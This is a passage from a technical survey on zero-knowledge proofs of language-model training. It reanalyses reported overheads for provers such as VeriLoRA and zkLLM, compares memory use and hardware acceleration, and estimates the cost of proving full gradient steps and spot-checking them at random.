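The times Liao and colleagues report for VeriLoRA give a lower overhead than their own estimate of about three orders of magnitude. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, an ordinary fine-tuning step takes 0.89 seconds and the proof takes 121.93 seconds, or 137 times as long. For LLaMA-2-7B, the ordinary step takes 1.12 seconds, so any proving time in the published range would be 109 to 223 times as long.

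Xia and colleagues reran the public code on an A100 and found overheads of 5,000 to 11,100 times for the 7-billion-parameter model. The test was not independent, because Taotao Wang is a corresponding author on both papers. Dividing each proving time by its overhead gives the reference time Xia and colleagues must have used.

| Tokens | Proving time, 7 billion parameters | Proving time, 13 billion parameters | Overhead (7 billion) | Implied reference step | Minimum for all 32 layers |
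|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.0 s | 44.7 s | 5,000 | 7.6 ms | 14 ms |
| 512 | 76.1 s | 94.8 s | 9,000 | 8.5 ms | 44 ms |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 327 s | 11,100 | 23 ms | 190 ms |

The last column is a lower limit on the time for a training step, based on the GPU's specifications. For 2,048 tokens, a forward pass of the whole model takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ floating-point operations. The backward pass takes about as many, because the gradient has to pass through the frozen matrices even though they don't change. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the step takes at least 0.19 seconds. For 64 tokens, memory bandwidth sets the limit, because the GPU has to read about 13 GB of weights in each pass.

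All three implied reference times are too short for the whole model. They also conflict with the same study's result for zkLLM, which implies that an ordinary forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes 0.19 seconds. That is eight times as long as this supposed forward and backward pass together.

The reference times are plausible for a single layer. Thirty-two layers at 23 milliseconds each would take 0.73 seconds, reasonably close to the 1.12 seconds Liao and colleagues measured for an ordinary step of the whole model.

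VeriLoRA's proving times also appear to cover only one layer. It took about 11.5 seconds to open its commitments to the frozen weights, regardless of input length. On the same server, zkLLM took 10.7 seconds for six openings in one layer, using the same type of commitment. To open the weights of 32 layers in 11.5 seconds, VeriLoRA would have to be about 30 times faster per layer than zkLLM. Its opening time rose by only 8 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 25 percent more layers and wider layers.

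If this reading is correct, the overhead of 11,100 is reasonable for one layer, but the proving time for a whole step is 32 times longer. The table compares both readings for 2,048 tokens, using the published reference time and an estimate for a GPU running at half its peak speed.

| What the 253 seconds cover | Proving time for a whole step | Overhead with a 1.12 s reference | Overhead with a 0.37 s reference |
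|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (more likely) | 2 hours 15 minutes | 7,200 | 22,000 |
| All 32 layers | 253 s | 226 | 680 |

The published proving times probably need the same correction. At 38 seconds per layer, even a 64-token proof would take about 20 minutes for 32 layers, far longer than the 249 seconds Liao and colleagues report for their slowest model. The main evidence against the correction is that they describe their proving times as totals and add up memory use over all layers. Counting the layers in one run of the public code would settle the question.

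For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments takes 46.7 percent of the proving time with 64 tokens and 26.1 percent with 2,048. Eliminating this work would make the prover 1.9 times faster on the short input and 1.35 times faster on the long one. Opening the frozen weights takes the same time at both lengths, while opening the intermediate values goes from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Lookups take another 27 to 39 percent of the proving time, and a smaller field would speed them up directly.

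Verification also took longer in the new runs. Xia and colleagues measured 11.6 to 39.7 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Liao and colleagues report 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

### VFT's missing model size

VFT, by Akgül and colleagues, proves each training update and checks the training data. The developer commits to a list of data sources, licenses and quotas, and the proof shows that each batch came from those sources under the declared sampling rule. The prover uses fixed-point arithmetic and lookups for softmax, which raises the fine-tuned model's perplexity by 2 to 3 percent. The proofs for all steps are combined into one that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

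Xia and colleagues list VFT's model size as not reported, so its overhead is unknown. At Sable's rate, proving a forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens would take about 10 seconds, and proving a full training step would take at least two or three times as long. A proving time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds would therefore match the fastest inference provers for a model of that size, but would be unremarkable for one with a few hundred million parameters.

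Akgül and colleagues tested ranks 8 and 16, and their longest time was 1.9 times the shortest. If rank explains this difference, most of the work is in the low-rank matrices, and the proof cannot cover much of the frozen model. But the number of GPUs also varied between two and four, which could explain the difference instead.

### VeriDP and the problem with small networks

Differentially private training computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens, or clips, any that exceed a fixed length. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The single matrix product XᵀdY doesn't give the length of each example's gradient, so the prover has to do extra work for every example. The highest published figure for VeriDP is 8.5 seconds per example. At that rate, a batch of 64 would take about nine minutes on one CPU core. *zkLLMPoT* cites about 100 hours for an earlier proof of differentially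 private training on CIFAR-10.

Xia and colleagues found that proving a training step with VeriDP took 92 and 143 times as long as running the step, but the models had 17 and 513 parameters. The proofs took 0.107 and 0.158 seconds, so each step must have taken just over a millisecond to run. A processor can do millions of multiplications in that time, and these models need only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly all of the millisecond must be the fixed time PyTorch takes to start each operation. Proving a step for a network with 102,000 parameters took 10.6 seconds. If that step also takes about a millisecond to run, proving it takes close to 10,000 times as long.

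The same problem makes zkDL's proving overhead hard to state. Its training step has about 1.9 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, which an A100 could finish in 0.025 milliseconds at half its peak speed. In practice, PyTorch's fixed overhead would bring the step to about a millisecond. A one-second proof would take about 1,000 times as long as the step in PyTorch and 40,000 times as long as the arithmetic alone. For large models, PyTorch's fixed overhead is negligible, so the two ratios would be much closer.

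Proving a training step can be slow even for simpler models. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) adapts a method for deep networks to linear and logistic regression, using multilinear KZG on BLS12-381. Proving one step with a batch of 256 and 23 features takes about 3 seconds and produces an 80 KB proof. A smaller batch does not make proving faster, because the sumchecks run over the whole dataset and use a list of bits to select the batch.

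Sharma also found and fixed a flaw in the verifier for linear regression. The verifier did not check that the errors used in the gradient matched the committed labels, so a prover could have trained on false errors. A proof of training has to check the forward pass, the backward pass, and the links between them.

### Proofs that skip the training steps

A developer can avoid proving every training step by proving something about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the weights to fit the test. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. This proof does not include a backward pass, and its measured parts take 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens and models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón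 and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a model is close to the mathematically best one for a committed dataset. This prevents a developer from biasing the model by choosing a favorable random seed, which a proof of every step would allow. It works only for convex problems such as logistic regression, where any local minimum of the loss is also the global one, so it does not apply to neural networks. Neither method can show how much computation a developer used or which data went into a large language model, so neither replaces proofs of the training steps for those purposes.

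### The state of hash-based training proofs

No one appears to have published a proof of a transformer's gradient step using a small field and a hash-based commitment. In their 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could run a large language model end to end. The survey was incomplete, since Sable and FlashProve do this for inference, but neither proves a backward pass.

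Kaizen may be an example of a hash-based proof for smaller networks. Its abstract calls the polynomial commitment "aggregatable" but doesn't name the scheme. The proof's size, 1.36 MB, doesn't show whether the scheme is hash-based, because it falls between the sizes of Expander's KZG and hash-based proofs. VFT commits to its training data with Merkle trees, but a prover can do that and still use elliptic curves for the rest of the proof.

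A hash-based prover could reuse much of zkDL's design. The ReLU equations and the stacking of layers and steps rely on sumcheck, which works with both elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments. The main change would be to replace the committed bits with lookups, because a hash-based commitment in a prime field takes as much work for a single bit as for any other field element.

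## Fitting the prover to memory and chips

Whether a proof can run at all often depends on memory. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, moving data took at most 8 percent of the proving time, but some provers failed because the GPU had too little memory. A small field reduces the memory per value, and handling one layer at a time lets a proof of a large model fit on a single GPU.

### Bytes per value

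A committed value takes 4 bytes in a 31-bit field, 8 in Goldilocks and 32 in a 254-bit field. Encoding at rate 1/2 produces two symbols per value, which adds 8 bytes in a 31-bit field and 16 in Goldilocks. An elliptic-curve prover doesn't expand its data, but with KZG it must store a curve point for every entry of its largest table. A point takes 64 bytes on BN254 and 96 on BLS12-381, and all tables share the same points. Hyrax needs only 4,096 points for a table of 2²⁴ entries.

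Lookups take more memory than the committed values. The tree that adds up the lookup fractions stores one fraction for every two lookups at its lowest stored level and half as many at each level above. This comes to about one fraction per lookup. Each fraction's numerator and denominator are random-looking numbers that take 16 bytes each in the degree-4 extension of a 31-bit field or the degree-2 extension of Goldilocks, and 32 bytes each in a 254-bit field.

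The table applies these sizes to the example layer, whose gradient step has 1.5 × 10⁸ committed values and 2.5 × 10⁸ lookups.

| Data | 31-bit field | Goldilocks | 254-bit field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed values | 0.6 GB | 1.2 GB | 4.8 GB |
| Codewords at rate 1/2 | 1.2 GB | 2.4 GB | – |
| Curve points (KZG on BN254) | – | – | 1.1 GB |
| Lookup tree | 8.1 GB | 8.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Total | 9.9 GB | 11.7 GB | 22.0 GB |

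The 254-bit prover needs 2.2 times as much memory as the 31-bit one, although its field elements are eight times as large. Either prover can reduce its memory use by building the lookup tree for one operation at a time. The largest tree, for AdamW, would still take 4.8 GB in the 31-bit field and 9.7 GB in the 254-bit field.

An elliptic-curve prover can also store quantized values as 2-byte integers until a sumcheck folds them with a random challenge. After the first fold, a table has half as many entries, but each takes 32 bytes, which is 16 bytes per original value. In a 31-bit field, the folded table takes 8 bytes per original value. Solberg reduces this to 4 by not storing the half-size table. In the next round, the prover rereads the original table, folds it twice and writes only the quarter-size result.

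Padding can nearly double any of these figures. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, extends each table to the next power of two. A feed-forward matrix of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 by 13,824 entries, slightly more than 2²⁶, so padding it to 2²⁷ would add 90 percent. Solberg instead packs the weights end to end, which adds only about 3 percent.

### Streaming the model and recomputing the witness

A whole model doesn't fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory in either design. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens has 6.4 × 10¹¹ committed values, which would take 2.6 TB in a 31-bit field and 20 TB in a 254-bit one.

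Solberg's prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time, in three passes:

1. It runs the model forward and commits to each layer's witness. It then discards the witness and keeps only the activations that pass from one layer to the next.
2. It goes through the layers from last to first. For each one, it recomputes the witness from the saved activations and runs the sumchecks and lookups.
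3. Once it knows which positions the verifier queries, it recomputes each witness again, encodes it again and reveals the requested symbols.

The saved activations take 5 bytes per entry. For 4,096 tokens and a width of 5,120, this is about 0.1 GB per layer, or 7 GB for all 64 layers.

Recomputing the witness takes about 42 milliseconds per layer at 4,096 tokens. Doing this twice for each of 64 layers takes 5.4 seconds, or 6 percent of the proving time. The whole third pass, including encoding and hashing, takes 11 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 53 seconds for 16,384, which is 12 to 13 percent of the total. An earlier version needed two more passes over the model, and removing them saved 8 to 12.5 percent.

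This method works only if the witness is quick to compute. Solberg's prover can use the GPU's ordinary 8-bit matrix operations because it proves an exact integer model. In the 2,048-token run by Xia and colleagues, zkLLM spent about 21 seconds per layer on the witness, so recomputing it twice would nearly double the proving time.

A proof of training would have to save more data. The gradients at layer boundaries would take about as much space as the activations. AdamW's two running averages are a bigger problem because, at 4 bytes per value, they would take about 260 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model, more than the 214 GB of main memory in Solberg's machine. Streaming from disk or splitting the model across machines would avoid this limit but add data transfers.

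### Measured memory peaks

The table lists the highest memory use in each run. Xia and colleagues measured all the provers except Sable and FlashProve, whose figures come from Solberg. Host memory is the computer's main memory. One GiB is about 7 percent more than one GB.

| Prover and workload | Commitment | GPU memory | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 13.6 GB | 0.1 GB |
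| VeriLoRA, 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 39.9 GB | 0.5 GB |
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion, 64 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 20.6 GB | 0.1 GB |
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion, 2,048 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 45.0–56.2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion model, 2,048 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 29.3 GB | 0.8 GB |
| DeepProve, 270 million, 64 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 21.7 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepProve, 270 million, 256 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 65.6 GB | 95 GB |
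| DeepProve, 270 million, 1,024 tokens | Elliptic-curve | 24.4 GB | 260 GB |
| ZKTorch, small feed-forward network | Elliptic-curve | – | 48 GB |
| Expander, one block, Hyrax or KZG | Elliptic-curve | – | 5.8 GB |
| Expander, one block, Orion | Hash-based | – | 5.9 GB |
| Sable, 32 billion, 4,096 tokens | Hash-based | 36.8 GiB | 101 GiB |
| Sable, 32 billion, 4 × 4,096 tokens | Hash-based | 63.5 GiB | 155 GiB |
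| Sable, 32 billion, 16,384 tokens | Hash-based | 71.8 GiB | 175 GiB |
| FlashProve, 401 billion (16 billion active) | Hash-based | Not given | About 260 GB |

VeriLoRA is the only prover in the table that covers a training step. For the 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, it reported using 45.0 GB of memory, while an external monitor recorded 56.2 GB. The difference may be memory that the program had reserved but was not using. Both figures exceed the capacity of a 40 GB card, but the proof finished on an 80 GB card.

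VeriLoRA's memory use has a fixed part and a part that grows with the input. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a straight line through the shortest and longest runs gives about 13 GB plus 13 MB per token. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the fixed part is 1.5 times as large. The number of weights per layer grows by nearly the same factor, 1.6, while the whole model grows by 1.9, so the fixed part is probably one layer's weights, at about 62 bytes per weight, or roughly two 32-byte field elements.

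The total memory a program allocates is a poor guide to how much memory its card needs. A VeriLoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 TB over the whole run, or roughly 90 GB per layer. It still fits on an 80 GB card because the program frees and reuses memory as it goes.

DeepProve needs more host memory for a 270-million-parameter model than Sable needs for one more than 100 times larger. Padding seems to be part of the reason. Runs with 576, 768 and 1,024 tokens all used 254 to 260 GB, and runs with 192 and 256 tokens both used about 95 GB, as if the program rounded each length up to a power of two. GPU memory is harder to predict, since it peaked at 256 tokens and was lower at 1,024.

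DeepProve also failed on a 40 GB card while committing to the model, because of the vocabulary embedding table, which stores a vector for each token and has about 1.7 × 10⁸ entries in this model. If DeepProve pads the table to 2²⁸ entries, the field elements would take 8.6 GB and the curve points another 17 GB.

Most of FlashProve's 260 GB is probably the model, since 401 billion weights at 4 bits each take 200 GB. Sable's host memory includes about 33 GiB of weights. Its GPU memory use depends on the largest layer, whose witness takes about 38 GB at 16,384 tokens. The same witness would take 300 GB in a 254-bit field, so an elliptic-curve prover would have to divide each layer into smaller pieces. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a single sequence of 32,768 tokens and on a batch of eight 4,096-token sequences.

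The 31-bit Expander run did not use much less memory than the 254-bit runs, although it should have if the witness determined peak memory. Something that doesn't depend on the field, such as the circuit description, may take up most of the space. Or the hash-based run may have held sixteen copies of the block, which would outweigh the savings from the smaller field.

### Provers designed to use little memory

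Some proof systems never hold the whole computation in memory. In Pappas and Papadopoulos's *Hobbit*, the prover generates the data as a stream and processes it through a fixed-size buffer. To prove a long sum, it splits the sum into buffer-sized pieces, merges them with random weights as they arrive, and then runs an ordinary sumcheck on the single piece that remains.

For a circuit with 2²⁶ gates, this reduced memory use from 121 GB to 1.3 GB but increased proving time from 811 to 998 seconds and proof size from 6.5 to 13.3 MB. A larger buffer makes the proof smaller. Making the buffer eight times larger shrank the proof from 25.1 to 4.5 MB but raised memory use from 1 to 3 GB.

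Hash-based commitments save memory because they need no stored curve points. Gemini and Epistle, two earlier low-memory provers, use KZG, so they must store curve points in proportion to the size of the circuit. For 2²⁸ gates, both needed about 12 GB and took 37 and 64 hours, while *Hobbit* needed 4.2 GB and took 68 minutes.

Pappas and Papadopoulos tested *Hobbit* on inference with small networks but not on training. For a network with 4.7 million parameters, *Hobbit* used 0.39 GB of memory, while the elliptic-curve system ezkl used 100 GB. However, *Hobbit* is a circuit prover, and at its measured speed on one thread it would take about 35 days to prove the 2 × 10¹¹ gates in the three matrix products of the example layer. Its streaming sumcheck would be more useful for training if a prover combined it with the direct method for matrix products.

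### What limits each operation on a GPU

A GPU program is usually limited by either memory bandwidth or arithmetic. Xia and colleagues tested an A100 that could copy 1.36 TB per second. On that GPU, an operation needs about seven integer instructions per byte to fully use both its memory bandwidth and its arithmetic capacity.

| Operation | Used by | Main limit | Share of copy bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
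| Multi-scalar multiplication | Elliptic-curve | Computation | 15–23% |
| Reed–Solomon encoding | Hash-based | Bandwidth | 74–76% |
| BLAKE3 hashing | Hash-based | Rate of load instructions | 12% |
| Sumcheck with quadratic polynomials | Both | Rate of integer instructions | 31–59% |
| Lookups with batched inversions | Both | Waiting between threads, instruction rate | 0.8–5% |

More memory bandwidth would therefore speed up encoding but do little for an MSM. Sumchecks and lookups, which both designs need, would benefit more from faster integer arithmetic.

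These limits depend on how the program works. The lookup program that Xia and colleagues tested computes many field inversions together, and its threads must wait for one another. Solberg's fraction tree avoids the inversions, and its large rounds reach 83 to 88 percent of the memory bandwidth. The sumchecks that test many constraints at once are limited by computation instead.

Researchers also disagree about what slows Fourier transforms over finite fields, the main step in Reed–Solomon encoding. Verma and colleagues found that these transforms take most of the proving time once the MSM is fast, and blamed the GPU's 32-bit integer units. Xia and colleagues measured transforms that used only 9 to 17 percent of the integer capacity, and attributed the delay to scattered memory access. The transform in their encoder supports this explanation, since a better data layout let it reach about three-quarters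 of the copy bandwidth on the same card.

### From a faster operation to a faster proof

If an operation takes a share f of the proving time and becomes s times faster, the whole proof becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Chimera*, present a sumcheck program that divides the work between a GPU and a CPU. According to Xia and colleagues, it makes sumcheck 8 times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. By the formula, sumcheck must have taken between 24 and 45 percent of the original time. After the speedup, the commitment became the main cost.

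The table gives other results, mostly as Xia and colleagues list them. The baselines differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| System | Commitment | Hardware | Speedup of one operation | Speedup of the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | Hash-based | GPU tensor cores | – | 36 over other GPU programs |
| Hirner and colleagues | Hash-based | FPGA | Up to 264 (committing) | 3.85 |
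| MORPH | Elliptic-curve | 8 TPUs | Up to 10 (transforms), 1.2 (MSM) | Not measured |
| PipeZK | Elliptic-curve | Custom chip | Up to 198 (transforms), 78 (MSM) | 5–10 over a CPU |
| SZKP | Elliptic-curve | Custom chip | – | 12 over a GPU |
| UniZK | Hash-based | Custom chip | – | 46 over a GPU |
| ZK-Flex | Elliptic-curve | Custom chip (simulated) | 2.7–4.2 (MSM, over another chip design) | 8–15 over a GPU, on neural networks |

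### Tensor cores and TPUs

AI developers already own GPUs with tensor cores, which multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Tensor cores might speed up proofs, but most provers don't use them. *TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites field arithmetic, sumcheck and the encoding for Brakedown as low-precision matrix products. Its prover took 0.215 seconds for a circuit with 2²⁵ multiplications, 955 times faster than a CPU. This time covers a whole proof on an existing GPU, so it is stronger evidence than a speedup of one operation.

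But the circuit was not a neural network. The example layer has 3,072 times as many multiplications, and proving them at the same rate would take about 11 minutes if the prover compiled each one into a gate. The direct sumcheck needs under 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic for the same multiplications. Tensor cores would therefore help more with the rest of the proof, but nobody has published a test of them on lookups, which make up much of that work.

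TPUs suit some parts of each design. In *MORPH*, Tong and colleagues ran transforms on TPUs up to 10 times faster than on a 2017 GPU, but the best result was for 753-bit numbers, which are much wider than those in the neural-network provers described here. At 256 bits, the TPUs were slower than the GPU on MSMs. An MSM sorts points into buckets, which moves data in small pieces, while a TPU works on 4 kB blocks. The number format also doubled memory use.

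The small-field design might fit TPUs better. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work in which TPUs set a speed record for transforms with moduli below 32 bits, the size used in KoalaBear provers. Those transforms had at most 2¹⁷ entries, compared with 2²⁴ in Solberg's prover. The result is promising for encoding, but it doesn't cover hashing or lookups.

### FPGAs and custom chips

FPGAs suit hash-based commitments because data can pass through the encoder and the hash function in one stream. Hirner and colleagues reorganized the random matrices of Orion's encoder to avoid scattered writes to memory, which made committing up to 264 times faster than with Orion's CPU software. Generating a complete proof became only 3.85 times faster, so about a quarter of the original time must have gone to steps other than committing.

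Custom chips could bring larger gains, but their neural-network results come from simulations. *ZK-Flex* (Putra, Duong and colleagues, 2026) presents a chip design for Groth16, an elliptic-curve proof system. In simulation, the chip proved a circuit for the image classifier VGG16, with 1.42 billion constraints, in 7.6 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for a GPU system. LegoZK, the only other custom chip that Xia and colleagues list with neural-network results, also exists only in simulation.

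A custom chip would still depend on memory. When Putra and colleagues added cores to the simulated chip, the speed of its external memory became the limit. The chip has 34 MB of on-chip memory, while the example layer's committed values take 4.8 GB in a 254-bit field.

Custom hardware doesn't clearly favor elliptic curves. *SZKP* (2024) describes a design that generates complete elliptic-curve proofs 12 times faster than a GPU, while UniZK, a design for hash-based proofs, is 46 times faster than a different GPU baseline. NoCap, another hash-based design, is 41 times faster than PipeZK, an elliptic-curve design, with the same chip resources. The two use different protocols and NoCap is newer, so the choice of commitment scheme accounts for only part of that gap.

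Most of these designs also speed up the wrong operations for neural networks. Of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, nine focus mainly on MSMs or transforms. None was built around lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. Proof systems have also moved from 256-bit to small fields within a few years. A chip designed for one field could therefore be outdated before it is ready, while GPU software is easier to adapt.

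## Estimating the cost of a full gradient step

No one has published a proof of a full gradient step for a large language model, so any figure for the proving time is an estimate. For a dense model with 13 billion parameters on an H100, the speeds of existing forward-pass provers suggest that a hash-based proof would take about 60 to 200 times as long as the step itself. An elliptic-curve proof at zkLLM's speed would take about 1,800 to 4,700 times as long. Both estimates are for training in integer arithmetic that the proof can reproduce exactly.

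### From a forward pass to a gradient step

An ordinary training step takes about 6 floating-point operations per parameter and token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 at most 989 trillion. If a GPU reaches 40 percent of its peak, training takes 0.048 picoseconds per parameter and token on an A100 and 0.015 on an H100.

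A full gradient step computes three matrix products in each linear layer, and a forward proof covers one of them, so the simplest estimate for the whole step is three times the forward proving time. The table applies this estimate to the proving rates that Solberg lists, in picoseconds per parameter per token.

| Prover | GPU | Forward proof (measured) | Gradient step proof (estimate) | Ordinary training | Overhead (estimate) |
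|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (elliptic-curve) | A100 | 30.2 | 90.6 | 0.048 | 1,900 |
| FlashProve (hash-based) | H100 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.015 | 110 |
| Sable (hash-based), 4 × 4,096 tokens | Counted as an H100 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.015 | 95 |
| Sable (hash-based), 16,384 tokens | Counted as an H100 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.015 | 150 |

Tripling the proving time leaves the overhead unchanged, because an ordinary training step also takes three times as long as a forward pass. The hash-based estimates are therefore close to 130, the overhead of Sable's forward proof relative to 16-bit prefill.

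The zkLLM row uses an older GPU, the A100, which lowers its overhead. An H100 trains about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, but it has only about 1.7 times the integer throughput and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth, which provers use. zkLLM's overhead would therefore rise to between 2,700 and 3,500 on an H100, and the hash-based overheads would fall to between 50 and 100 on an A100. Chipmakers have improved the tensor cores used for training faster than the parts of the GPU that provers use, so the same prover can have a higher overhead on a newer GPU.

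A large batch would reduce zkLLM's proving time per token by at most a quarter, the share that openings take at 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues found for low-rank fine-tuning that the time to open fixed weights hardly depends on the number of tokens. VeriLoRA's measured steps can't be used to check the estimate because it is unclear how many layers the timings cover, so the overhead could be either a few hundred or more than 7,000.

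### Testing the factor of three

At the same precision, the forward and backward passes of the example layer together need at least twice as many committed values and lookups as the forward pass alone, which needs 3.4 × 10⁷ committed values and 5.0 × 10⁷ lookups. For softmax, the backward pass doubles the committed values and triples the lookups. These counts exclude the optimizer.

The 8-bit format that Solberg uses for inference also needs changes before it works for gradients. Activations have 24 bits between layers. Before each matrix product, the prover rounds them to 8 bits and gives each token's row of X its own power-of-two scale. Each column of W also has its own scale. Each entry of Y = XW comes from one row of X and one column of W, so the prover can add up the 8-bit products and then apply both scales to the sum.

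This doesn't work for dW = Xᵀ·dY, which sums products from different tokens. Suppose two products are both stored as 100, but the first has a scale of 1 and the second a scale of 1/16. They stand for 100 and 6.25, so the prover can't add the stored numbers directly. The same problem affects dX = dY·Wᵀ, which sums over the columns of W.

One solution is to round X, dY and W a second time, with scales that suit the backward products. Each extra rounding takes one committed value and two lookups per entry. For X and dY, this raises the layer's combined forward and backward work from 2 to about 2.6 times the forward work alone. Rounding W again adds to the work per weight, as the optimizer does.

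If gradients need 16 bits, a 31-bit prover also has to split each entry of dY into two bytes and prove two products instead of one. A KoalaBear prover must also divide the sum for dW into blocks, which would add about 1 percent to the proving time for a step of 4.2 million tokens.

No one has measured how much extra precision gradients need in such a proof. If wider numbers doubled all the backward work, the whole step would take about 4 times as long to prove as the forward pass. Taking the whole step as 2 to 4 times the forward pass gives an overhead of 60 to 200 for the hash-based provers and 1,800 to 4,700 for zkLLM on an H100. The upper end is less likely for elliptic curves because their wide field avoids splitting the wider numbers.

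Proving exact floating-point gradients would take far more work. Numbers in BF16, the 16-bit format most developers train in, range from about 2⁻¹³³ to 2¹²⁸. Writing them all as integers with one common scale would take 261 bits, which is already too many for a 254-bit field, and their products would take twice as many. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that in a 31-bit field each operation would take about 121 times as much work. This estimate probably assumes that each number is split into eleven pieces, so that multiplying two numbers takes 11 × 11 = 121 small products. The exact result would still differ from the GPU's, because the GPU rounds as it adds.

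Training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would avoid the rounding problem, and current GPUs support it. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely this way, and Solberg's accuracy tests cover only inference with a model already trained in floating point. The estimates therefore depend on a training method that no one has shown to work at this scale.

### Committing to weights that change at every step

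The estimates so far leave out the new commitment to the weights that full training requires at every step. Published times for one-off commitments give a rough idea of how long this would take. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to 13 billion weights on an A100, or 76 nanoseconds per weight. FlashProve took 2,324 seconds for 400.7 billion 4-bit weights, or 5.8 nanoseconds per weight. At that rate, 13 billion weights would take 75 seconds.

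This takes a smaller share of the proof as the batch grows, as does the rest of the work per weight. The table gives estimated shares of the total proving time for a step. The AdamW columns are based on five committed values per weight at the same rate and leave out AdamW's lookups.

| Tokens per step | zkLLM, weights only | zkLLM, AdamW | FlashProve, weights only | FlashProve, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
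| 2,048 | 29% | 67% | 63% | 89% |
| 65,536 | 1.3% | 6% | 5% | 21% |
| 4.2 million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

With a batch of 2,048 tokens, committing to only the weights takes longer than the rest of the proof at FlashProve's rates, but not at zkLLM's. With AdamW, the commitments take longer than the rest at both papers' rates. At 4.2 million tokens, a realistic batch for a large run, the commitment time is negligible. These comparisons hold for models of any size, because the commitment time and the rest of the proving time both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

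Solberg's cost model gives a separate estimate that includes AdamW's lookups. On an H100, it puts proving time at about 0.23 nanoseconds per committed value and 0.15 per lookup. With five committed values and nine lookups per weight, the total is 2.5 nanoseconds per weight. Actual times were 1.6 to 2.5 times the model's predictions, so 4 to 6 nanoseconds is more realistic. For 13 billion weights, this is 50 to 80 seconds per step, about 0.1 percent of the proving time for 4.2 million tokens.

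The published commitment rates depend more on how the two programs were written than on the designs they use. Committing to 13 billion values would take about 0.5 seconds at Solberg's encoding and hashing speeds, compared with 75 seconds at FlashProve's rate. For elliptic curves with small weights, the A100's instruction rate sets a rough lower limit of 4 seconds, compared with 986 seconds at zkLLM's rate. FlashProve's rate might also be higher for wider weights, since a prover can pack several 4-bit weights into one 64-bit field element.

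### Whether additive commitments make updates cheaper

Because elliptic-curve commitments are additive, a prover that has committed to the old weights W and the update U doesn't have to commit to the new weights W′ separately. But it still has to commit to U, which has as many entries as W.

A hash-based prover can commit to W′ instead of U. The difference between the openings of W and W′ at the same point is the value of U there. Both designs therefore commit to one new table per step, so additivity doesn't reduce the number of committed values.

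Committing to the update U instead of the new weights W′ can reduce the size of the committed values. If the weights have 32 bits and the updates 16, committing to U in a large table takes about one point addition per nonzero entry, instead of two per entry for W′. This saves about half the point additions in one commitment, or more if the update leaves most weights unchanged.

AdamW's running average of the gradients offers a larger saving. With the usual settings, the new average is 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the gradient. Ten times the new average is then nine times the old average plus the gradient, so the prover can compute a commitment to it from the commitments it already has to the old average and the gradient. This works only if the prover doesn't round the average. Each step then adds 3.3 bits to the numbers, and after about 65 steps they would no longer fit in a 254-bit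 field. The prover would then have to round the average and commit to it from scratch. The same method doesn't work for AdamW's other average, which uses squared gradients, because the prover can't get a commitment to the squares by adding commitments.

Reed–Solomon codes are also additive, so a hash-based prover could add the encoded update to the encoded weights, but it would still have to hash the result because hashes are not additive. With millions of tokens per step, neither shortcut would noticeably change the total proving time.

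### What a 10 percent proving budget buys

Ordinary training for 100,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each would take about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, or 23,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With the factor of three, a hash-based proof would take 22 to 34 GPU-hours for one step and 2.2 to 3.4 million GPU-hours for all of them. At zkLLM's speed, proving all the steps would take 60 to 80 million GPU-hours.

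If the developer sets aside 10 percent of the training compute for proofs, the share of steps it can prove is 0.1 divided by the overhead.

| Design | Overhead (estimate) | Share of steps | Steps out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-based | 60–200 | 0.05–0.17% | 50–170 |
| Elliptic-curve, at zkLLM's speed | 1,800–4,700 | 0.002–0.006% | 2–6 |

A verifier could choose these steps at random. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen parts of training. If a developer falsifies a fraction c of the steps, n random checks find at least one falsified step with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

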